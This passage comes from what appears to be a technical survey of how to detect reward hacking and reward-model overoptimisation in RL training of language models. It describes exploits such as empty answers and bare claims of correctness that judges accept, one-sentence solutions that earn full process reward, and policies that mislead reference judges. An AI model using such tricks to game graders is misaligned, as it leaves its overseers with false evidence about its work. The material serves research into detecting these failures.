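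The test covered 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with pools of 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of the ranking was at least as good as the average answer. The other six were all in code generation. In one of those, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 points at N = 32. In three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

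Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help about as well as the quality of the top-ranked answers did (ROC-AUC 0.972 against 0.983), but the best-of-N curve also shows how much selection the critic can tolerate. That amount can depend on small details. For one reward model on mathematics, the peak moved from N = 64 to N = 4 when the researchers gave it the answer alone instead of the question and answer. Hiding the question while keeping the usual format did not have this effect, so the change in format may have caused the shift.

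A reward model's own scores cannot replace the labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models with N as high as 405. The model that gave its top-ranked responses the highest scores had the worst top-ranked responses according to a separate reward model.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned the curves into a single number. They drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to both the reward model's scores and the true accuracy. Their *degree of overoptimisation* is:

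γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve)

A γ of zero means the curves coincide. Like the proxy gap, γ requires both measurements to be on the same scale, and it counts every difference between the curves, including harmless ones.

Across 14 reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in how well policies did after PPO. It also tracked best-of-64 results closely, but that is less surprising, because γ itself comes from best-of-n selection. Measuring it took over 500,000 calls to each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test set that would predict it. They compared 16 designs:

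| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 | 3% |
| One, from GPT-4o | Three versions of one answer in different styles | 21% |
| One, from GPT-4o | Three, from different models | 92% |
| Three, from different models | Three, from different models | 94% |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. The correct solutions, written by humans, averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the incorrect machine-written ones, so a reward model could separate correct from wrong by length alone. The second row suggests that restyling a single answer covers too few of the errors a reward model can make. Edited pairs are better for diagnosing a suspected bias than for choosing between reward models.

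Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test set just to match γ. Some of the designs that matched γ best were worse at predicting PPO results than designs that matched it slightly less closely. The study used only 14 reward models and one main subject, so small differences between designs may also be due to chance.

Best-of-N selection has limits as a test of how a reward model will perform in training. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model can be ideal for selection and still train a policy slowly, because selection ignores how far apart the scores are. A pool of samples also reveals little about outputs that are too rare to appear in it more than a few times. If the policy produces some overrated answer once in 10,000 outputs, a pool of 32 answers to each of 500 prompts would contain it once or twice, which is too few to affect the curve. A training run of 1,000 steps with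 2,048 outputs each would produce it about 200 times, even if training never made it more common.

### Auditing exposure

Lyu and colleagues developed a test that measures how often the policy produces a particular kind of bad answer as well as how often the critic accepts it. The researchers studied 14 known patterns of empty answer that some LLM judges accept, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. For each one they defined:

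exposure = (how often the starting policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

Multiplying this by the number of outputs per training step gives the expected number of false rewards per step. The figures below are already multiplied by 256, the number of outputs per step.

Suppose a judge accepts pattern A 90% of the time and pattern B only 40% of the time, but the policy writes A in 0.5% of its outputs and B in 3%. With 256 outputs per step, A receives about 1.2 false rewards per step (256 × 0.005 × 0.90) and B receives about 3.1 (256 × 0.03 × 0.40). Training therefore reinforces B sooner, although testing the judge alone would have made A look like the bigger problem.

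The audit takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance by giving each judge a fixed example of every pattern on 471 problems. They measured frequency by sampling 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each difficulty level, about 5% of the number in one training run. They recorded the exposures before training.

The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The researchers therefore added them to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every share. Because the shares didn't depend on which patterns the judges accepted, the experiment could separate the effect of frequency from that of acceptance.

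There were 36 main runs of 300 GRPO steps, with seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, easy or hard prompts, and the three starting policies.
- Nine runs tested three further judges on hard prompts.
- Three control runs used policies fine-tuned without the patterns.

A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that contained it and were accepted despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. At least one pattern was exploited in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in two.

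The researchers also measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from the rest in the first 24 runs:

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 0.847 |
| The judge's ordinary accuracy | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate identifies dangerous patterns nearly as well as exposure does here, so testing the judge alone finds most of them. Exposure better predicts which ones the policy exploits first.

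Accuracy on normal answers did not predict which judge the policy would exploit more often. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's normal answers, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts. Another had a balanced accuracy of 0.933 and was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Normal answers rarely contain these patterns, so accepting them barely affected measured accuracy.

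The 12 exploited runs share three starting policies, so they are less independent than they seem. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a better test. The researchers added two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose them so that exposure gave a different prediction from acceptance or from frequency. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first and a range of steps in which this would happen.

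In four other runs, a rule blocked one pattern. Exposure predicted which pattern was exploited first in three of them, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally been exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. Fixing a single flaw may achieve little if the pattern with the next-highest exposure has nearly as much.

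### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 exploited runs used hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy ones five to seven times. The difference follows from how GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of:

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

(The factor of 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard prompts and 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of about 1.8 on a hard prompt and 0.7 on an easy one, so a false reward had about 2.6 times as much effect on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

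Training makes a pattern more common, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Pattern B's 40% acceptance rate is above average on hard prompts but below average on easy ones, where training would discourage it. Lyu and colleagues tested a refined score that replaces the false-positive rate with its excess over the average acceptance rate, scaled by the standard deviation. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking patterns on easy prompts lower. The hard and easy prompts also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

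The same reasoning explains why exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once pattern B fills most of the policy's outputs, the average acceptance rate is close to 40%, far below pattern A's 90%. A can then take over if the policy still writes it occasionally. In six runs, a second pattern rose after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

The evidence comes from one small policy, short runs, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns already known to researchers. A larger policy may find a pattern that is not on the list. The frequencies were artificial, and none of the control runs led to exploitation. The level that separated exploited patterns from the others, about 1.9 false rewards per step, may not apply to other training set-ups.

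Natural exploits may be too rare to measure with a few thousand samples. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate their rates by prompting the policy with reasoning that makes an exploit more likely, then correcting for how unlikely the policy was to produce that reasoning on its own. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

### Pilot runs

A pilot run carries out a small part of the planned training with the same policy, critic and optimiser. At regular intervals, developers use both the critic and a reference measurement to grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts. Unlike the other tests, a pilot can expose the critic's errors on outputs that the starting policy never produces.

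In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the researchers made this comparison on 2,000 prompts every 300 steps. They point out that comparing average scores can miss disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs. Developers with a small labelling budget should therefore label some of the highest-scoring outputs as well as a random sample, and report results for the two groups separately.

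If the reference falls while the critic's score rises, the pilot has exposed a problem before the full run. A clean pilot is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, because exploitation can start late. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, policies exploited six planted biases, and a 100-step pilot would have caught only two of them. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that coding policies learn to predict what a flawed test will accept before they start exploiting it. Measurements of this ability, taken with direct questions, predicted when exploitation would begin and how severe it would be, even while it was still rare. Adding such questions to a pilot could make a clean result more informative.

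Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used small pilot runs to forecast hacking in larger runs. Their simulator, *SimHack*, tracks the probability that the policy's answer to each coding prompt is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers, then updates the probabilities for all prompts using effects learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted when hacks would make up half the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model, under eight training recipes that the simulator had not seen. The median prediction was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because the point at which hacking starts varies a lot between repeated runs.

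In these experiments, a policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point, and the timing changed with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt. Developers can therefore use an exposure audit to compare patterns within one planned run, but they shouldn't use it to compare runs with different recipes.

The simulator requires a detector that can already recognise the hack, and its recipes all drew on the same pool of prompts. It was still useful for planning within those limits. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four prompt orders, which in real training reached the halfway point 96.6% later on average than four standard orders. The loopholes remained, so a longer run could still have reached them.

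## How much of the gain an independent measurement confirms

After training, developers can grade both the starting policy and the trained one with a reference measurement that wasn't used in the training run. This lets them estimate how much of the proxy gain is real, provided that the policy hasn't also learned to exploit errors in the reference.

### Subtracting the two rises

The simplest method is to score the same outputs from before and after training with both the critic and the reference, then subtract the rise in the reference score from the rise in the critic score. The difference is the *unconfirmed gain*, an estimate of the change in the proxy gap.

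Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, did this for computer-use agents, which are models that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and an operating system. In some runs the reward came from one of three model-based judges: their own SeekJudge, CUAJudge or OS-Themis. In others it came from the rules supplied with the tasks, which check the state of the software. The rules also graded every training attempt, whatever the reward. These are the changes over 75 steps, in percentage points and averaged over the three kinds of task:

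| Source of reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise under the rules | Unconfirmed gain | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge's pass rate rose the most, but the rules confirmed only about a sixth of the rise. They confirmed 69% of the rise for SeekJudge and 63% for OS-Themis. The results have no confidence intervals, so the difference between those two may be due to chance.

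OS-Themis was much stricter than the rules throughout training, and the gap hardly changed. CUAJudge began stricter than the rules and ended more lenient, so at some point during training the two pass rates were equal. A developer who compared the pass rates only at that point would have seen no problem.

The zero for the rule-based reward is uninformative because the same rules serve as both critic and reference. The policies trained on the rules gained the most on the training tasks, but on new tasks they succeeded 30.2% of the time, about the same as the 31.6% for policies trained on SeekJudge. Each kind of task had at most 24 training examples, so the policies may have learned details specific to those examples. Developers should therefore measure the gain on held-out prompts.

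SeekJudge also had an advantage in this comparison, because its final score comes from a small statistical model that Wan and colleagues had fitted to the rules' verdicts on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy. The rules were therefore not a fully independent reference for SeekJudge.

Some of the unconfirmed gain may be real, because rules also make mistakes. On another set of tasks, a person re-examined 71 attempts on which the rules and a different judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the judge on 48. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with human labels, rules accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts. If the rules used to check CUAJudge had that recall and accepted no failed attempts, they would register about 56% of a real improvement. CUAJudge's 5.1 confirmed points would then represent a true gain of about 9 points, still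 far below 30.1.

### Failures that the critic newly rewards

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares the starting and trained policies' answers prompt by prompt, which helps identify the outputs behind the unconfirmed gain in a way that subtracting averages can't. The researchers score both answers with the training reward and keep the prompts where the trained policy's answer scores higher. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the share of those higher-scoring answers that the reference judge labels as reward hacking.

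The policies had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward was based only on whether the policy refused. It subtracted 3 points for answering a risky question but only 1.5 for refusing a harmless one, so refusing was safer in doubtful cases. After training on this reward, the reference judge labelled 42.6% of the answers from the smallest policy, which had 2 billion parameters, as hacking. The share was higher among answers that scored above the starting policy's. This was also true of a 32-billion-parameter policy, and of both sizes under a better reward that also compared the answer with a reference answer.

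The researchers conclude that training created failures. The rate alone can't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the starting policy's answer was also a failure. Suppose the trained policy fails on 30 of 100 prompts. Its answer scores higher than the starting policy's on 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 answers are failures. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 50%, well above the overall failure rate of 30%. But if the starting policy had already failed on 18 of those 20 prompts, training created only two new failures among them. On the other 18, it replaced a failure with a higher-scoring failure. Developers who use this measure should also report the starting policy's failure rate on the same prompts.

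Comparing answers prompt by prompt can also reveal harm that doesn't show up in an average. With the better reward, the reference judge rated the largest policy's answers an average of 0.22 points higher than the starting policy's, on a scale from 0 to 10, but 26.4% of the largest policy's answers were worse.

### Rewording the trained policy's outputs

Developers can also edit the trained policy's outputs and measure how much of the reward remains. Tiwari and colleagues did this with the kind of process reward model that had passed their style tests before training.

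One experiment used a process reward model as the only source of reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems from AIME 2024. When the reward came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. In this set-up, a solution's reward was the lowest score among its steps. A solution that makes no mathematical claims contains no wrong step, so it gets full reward.

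Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork policy's gain in reward came from style. They reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

The remaining 57% may not be real improvement, because rewording can show that reward depends on style but doesn't detect errors in how the reward model scores content. Accuracy had hardly changed on the training problems, so most of the surviving reward probably went to content that the reward model scores too highly, such as elaborate but wrong reasoning.

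The 43% is also a rough estimate, because the researchers didn't reword the untrained policy's solutions for comparison. In their tests before training, rewording lowered Skywork's scores by 0.02 on average. If rewording lowered the scores of the untrained policy's solutions by the same amount, the share due to style would be about 38%.

Two differences may explain why a reward model could pass a style test and then give so much reward for style. The style tests used a larger Skywork model, with 7 billion parameters. They also started from ordinary solutions, while training had selected wording that scored unusually well, so almost any change to that wording was likely to lower the score. Developers should therefore repeat their style tests on the trained policy's outputs.

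Tiwari and colleagues also ran gradient-based searches for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The Qwen model resisted these searches but still failed as a training reward.

### Judge errors and rubric omissions

A policy trained on a rubric can gain false reward because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these problems separately.

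For judge errors, they used the reference panel described earlier, which consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, models from three different companies. Across four training runs, they collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. A language model's descriptions of these errors fell into three groups:

| Judge's error | Share of cases |
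|---|---|
| The answer met only part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% |
| The answer never stated the required content, or left out its supporting detail | 34.6% |
| The answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point | 29.4% |

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. But the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have triggered more of the kinds of errors the judge already made, rather than new kinds. If so, developers could find the main types by checking a sample of the starting policy's answers.

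HealthBench, an outside benchmark, gave similar results for the medical policies. The policy trained with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316.

To find out what the rubrics omitted, the researchers had the three panel models compare the starting and trained policies' answers with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the starting policy on 78.4%.

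On seven-point scales, the panel rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and the trained policy's answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't train on rubrics with different weights.

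HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards including something in the response. A higher HealthBench score can therefore confirm that a policy satisfies such criteria better, but the benchmark may miss the same faults as the training rubrics.

The panel's preferences without a rubric could be wrong too. The researchers compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, so we don't know whether doctors would also prefer the starting policy's answers. But a bias towards long answers can't explain the result, because the panel preferred the shorter ones.

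Grading with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also tested a diagnostic that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

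The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would after seeing it.

In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. Two curves that rise and then level off will often be highly correlated, so the timing of the peaks is stronger evidence. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of the run, so with the weak judge it didn't show when to stop. The diagnostic only measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits.

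### When the policy misleads the reference

A policy can learn to mislead a reference judge that never supplies its reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a 120-billion-parameter open model as its "gold" judge. The gold judge's scores on about 164,000 examples served as training data for smaller judges, some of which gave a score immediately while others reasoned first. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training policies, and the gold judge graded those policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

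Policies trained with immediate-answer judges approached the maximum training score while their scores from the gold judge fell, which showed that the training gains were not real. With the main reasoning judges, both scores rose to high levels, so subtracting one increase from the other would have suggested that most of the gain was real.

But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it consistently misled the judge instead of doing the task. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers. In creative writing, it beat the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against the policy's strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

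The reasoning judges' training may have contributed, since they learned from the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the gold judge's scores did reveal that the resulting policies were exploiting their judges. At 4 billion parameters, the two kinds of reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A critic that imitates the reference closely may also copy its weaknesses, and the policy can then learn to exploit both. A reference that had no part in building the critic is therefore safer, but it may not be enough, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges and the policy misled it too.

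The choice of reference can also affect which critic looks best. The gold judge reasoned before answering, and reasoning judges seemed to produce better policies. Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that answered immediately and found the reverse. The studies differ in other ways, but in both, the critics that resembled the reference judge did better.

With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A sudden rise like this is a good reason to read some of the outputs, even if the critic and the reference agree.

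### How much a panel of judges adds

Using several judges as the reference helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the correct answer.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of independent outputs in a group also applies to judges:

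effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

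People disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable minority answers. But Kohli also found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where the judges compared pairs of model outputs, so the result isn't limited to ambiguous sentences. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives an exact variance ratio for average errors only when all the judges' errors have the same variance, so the number of effective votes is approximate.

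*SynthAVE* (2026) found that a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt had about 2.6 effective votes but was still more accurate than any of its members. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a judge from a new family is therefore more useful than adding another prompt for the same model.

When a panel is used to measure a gain, its errors also need to be independent of the training critic's. Suppose the critic and all the panel members overrate confident answers. If training makes the policy more confident but no better, all their scores rise and the panel confirms a false gain. Mahmoud and colleagues count only unanimous rejections, so they miss any error that even one panel member shares with the training critic. They therefore treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds.

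### Correcting the acceptance rate

Human labellers are less likely to share a language model's errors, but labelling every output would be too expensive. For a verifier, developers can use a smaller number of labels to estimate its error rates and then correct its acceptance rate. Rearranging the earlier equation, acceptance = TPR × c + FPR × (1 − c), gives the share of outputs that are correct:

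c = (acceptance − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. The verifier must be better than chance, meaning its TPR must be higher than its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

In the worked example used to split a rise in acceptance, the acceptance rate rose from 0.42 to 0.625 while the share of correct outputs rose from 0.40 to 0.50. Before training, TPR was 0.90 and FPR was 0.10, so the formula gives (0.42 − 0.10) / 0.80, which is the true starting share of 0.40. The result after training depends on which error rates we use:

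| Error rates used after training | Calculation | Estimated share correct | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rates (0.95 and 0.30) | (0.625 − 0.30) / 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Old rates (0.90 and 0.10) | (0.625 − 0.10) / 0.80 | 0.656 | 0.256 |
| No correction | – | – | 0.205 |

The new rates recover the true gain. Correcting with the old rates gives a worse estimate than making no correction, because it counts the whole rise in acceptance as real and then enlarges it by dividing by 0.80.

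Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two different models. On biology questions, one judge had a Youden index of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led, in one biology comparison, to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was more accurate. Developers shouldn't assume that error rates stay the same after training either. A starting policy and its trained version are more alike than two unrelated models, but training favours outputs that the critic wrongly accepts.

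Developers can check whether to use the same error rates for both policies by labelling outputs from each and comparing the Youden index. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, they shouldn't use the same rates. Fiedler warns that an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify using the same rates, because a small set of labels can miss an important change. The check also removes most of the saving, since it requires labelled outputs from both policies.

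The correction is unreliable when the Youden index is small, because the formula divides by it. The judge that Cai and colleagues tested without reference answers had an index of at most 0.04. At an index of 0.04, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate would change the estimate by 25 percentage points.

Having few labels or a very lenient judge can cause similar problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a film dataset with only three labelled examples of one class, where three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23. When the judge flags no cases, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less.

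### Combining many scores with a few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* also corrects a judge's scores with human labels, but doesn't divide by the Youden index. According to *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), the aim is to get narrower confidence intervals by combining a few human labels with many scores from an automatic judge that may be biased. The basic estimate is:

estimate = average score of all outputs + average of (human label − score) over the labelled outputs

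Suppose a judge accepts 62.5% of 10,000 outputs from the trained policy. People label a random 200 of them and find 52% correct, while the judge accepts 65% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is 13 points too high on the labelled outputs, so the estimate for all outputs is 62.5 − 13 = 49.5%. The judge accepted more of the labelled outputs than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The estimate adjusts for this, whereas the human labels alone would give 52%.

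A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's scores affect the result. In Fiedler's notation, the estimate is:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average score of all outputs − average score of the labelled outputs)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate is about as precise as one from the human labels alone. The method also works with graded scores, and it doesn't assume that the judge's errors are random.

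Developers need labels for outputs from both policies, because the correction is specific to the outputs that people labelled. In the earlier example, the average label minus the average score is 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02 before training and 0.50 − 0.625 = −0.125 afterwards. Applying each policy's own correction gives an estimated gain of 0.10. If developers apply the starting policy's correction to both, it cancels when they subtract, and the basic method gives 0.205, which is the proxy gain.

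We can also work out how precise each method would be in this example. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 independent outputs from each policy and people label a random 200 from each. These are the 95% margins for the true gain of 0.10:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.097 |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | ±0.094 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±0.072 |
| PPI++ | ±0.067 |

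The Rogan–Gladen correction is hardly more precise than the human labels alone, even though it also uses 20,000 judge scores. To match the precision of PPI++ using only human labels, developers would need about 420 labels for each policy, so here the judge saves about half of the labelling.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Evaluations will therefore still need human labels as policies become as capable as their judges.

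In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), prediction-powered inference worked fairly well with labels for only 5% of the items. On three benchmarks, its 95% intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time.

The basic method requires people to label a random sample of each policy's outputs. If they label only the highest-scoring outputs, the correction will apply to those outputs and not to the policy's average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation also assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. Developers should therefore decide in advance how many outputs to label. If they keep adding labels until the gain looks significant, the usual confidence intervals will be misleading.

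## Control runs and what a report should contain

Human labels or an exact answer key can show that a trained policy is more accurate than before, but not that the critic's scores caused the improvement. Training also changes how the policy formats its answers and which of its existing habits it relies on, and some of those changes raise accuracy whatever the reward is. To find out what the critic contributed, developers have to repeat the training with a reward that lacks the critic's information and see how much of the gain remains.

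### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems.

| Reward | What earned a score of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
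| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. A random reward has a Youden index of zero, so in theory the policy should have changed only by chance. The trained policy did solve more of the benchmark's problems, so the gain wasn't an error in the benchmark.

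The gains from random or incorrect rewards mostly disappeared in other models and on newer problems. Llama and OLMo models trained on these rewards usually stayed about the same or got worse. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, and correct ones added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, rewards other than the correct answers changed its accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

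Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers already contained code, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

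Prompting alone could also bring out the habit. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. In a separate post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that a prompt irrelevant to the task beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points.

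### Three explanations

When rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised answers are correct too. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so correct answers get an average advantage of zero. The high share of correct answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping supplies the training signal that random rewards lack. With a limit of 20%, clipping never blocks an increase for a token whose probability is 0.85, because its limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, after which clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. Random updates therefore tend to favour whatever the model already does often. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although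 some unclipped runs still reached high accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings and found nearly the reverse. Their unclipped runs often improved, while clipped ones could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That ratio doesn't rule out a meaningful effect from clipping, because under random rewards the larger part averages zero, while a small bias in one direction can add up over many updates. The improvement in unclipped runs is better evidence, because it shows that clipping can't be the only cause of the gains.

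A second explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the benchmark's problems during its original training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a benchmark newer than both models.

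Wu and colleagues then trained on freshly generated arithmetic, which the model can't have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the policy. These results fit the contamination explanation, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random or wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. But the arithmetic problems were long sums with decimal answers, which differ from MATH-500 in many other ways that could also explain the results. Wu and colleagues also found a simpler cause for much of the apparent gain on MATH-500. The official chat template lowers the untrained model's accuracy, and training partly just brings the model back to what it could do without the template.

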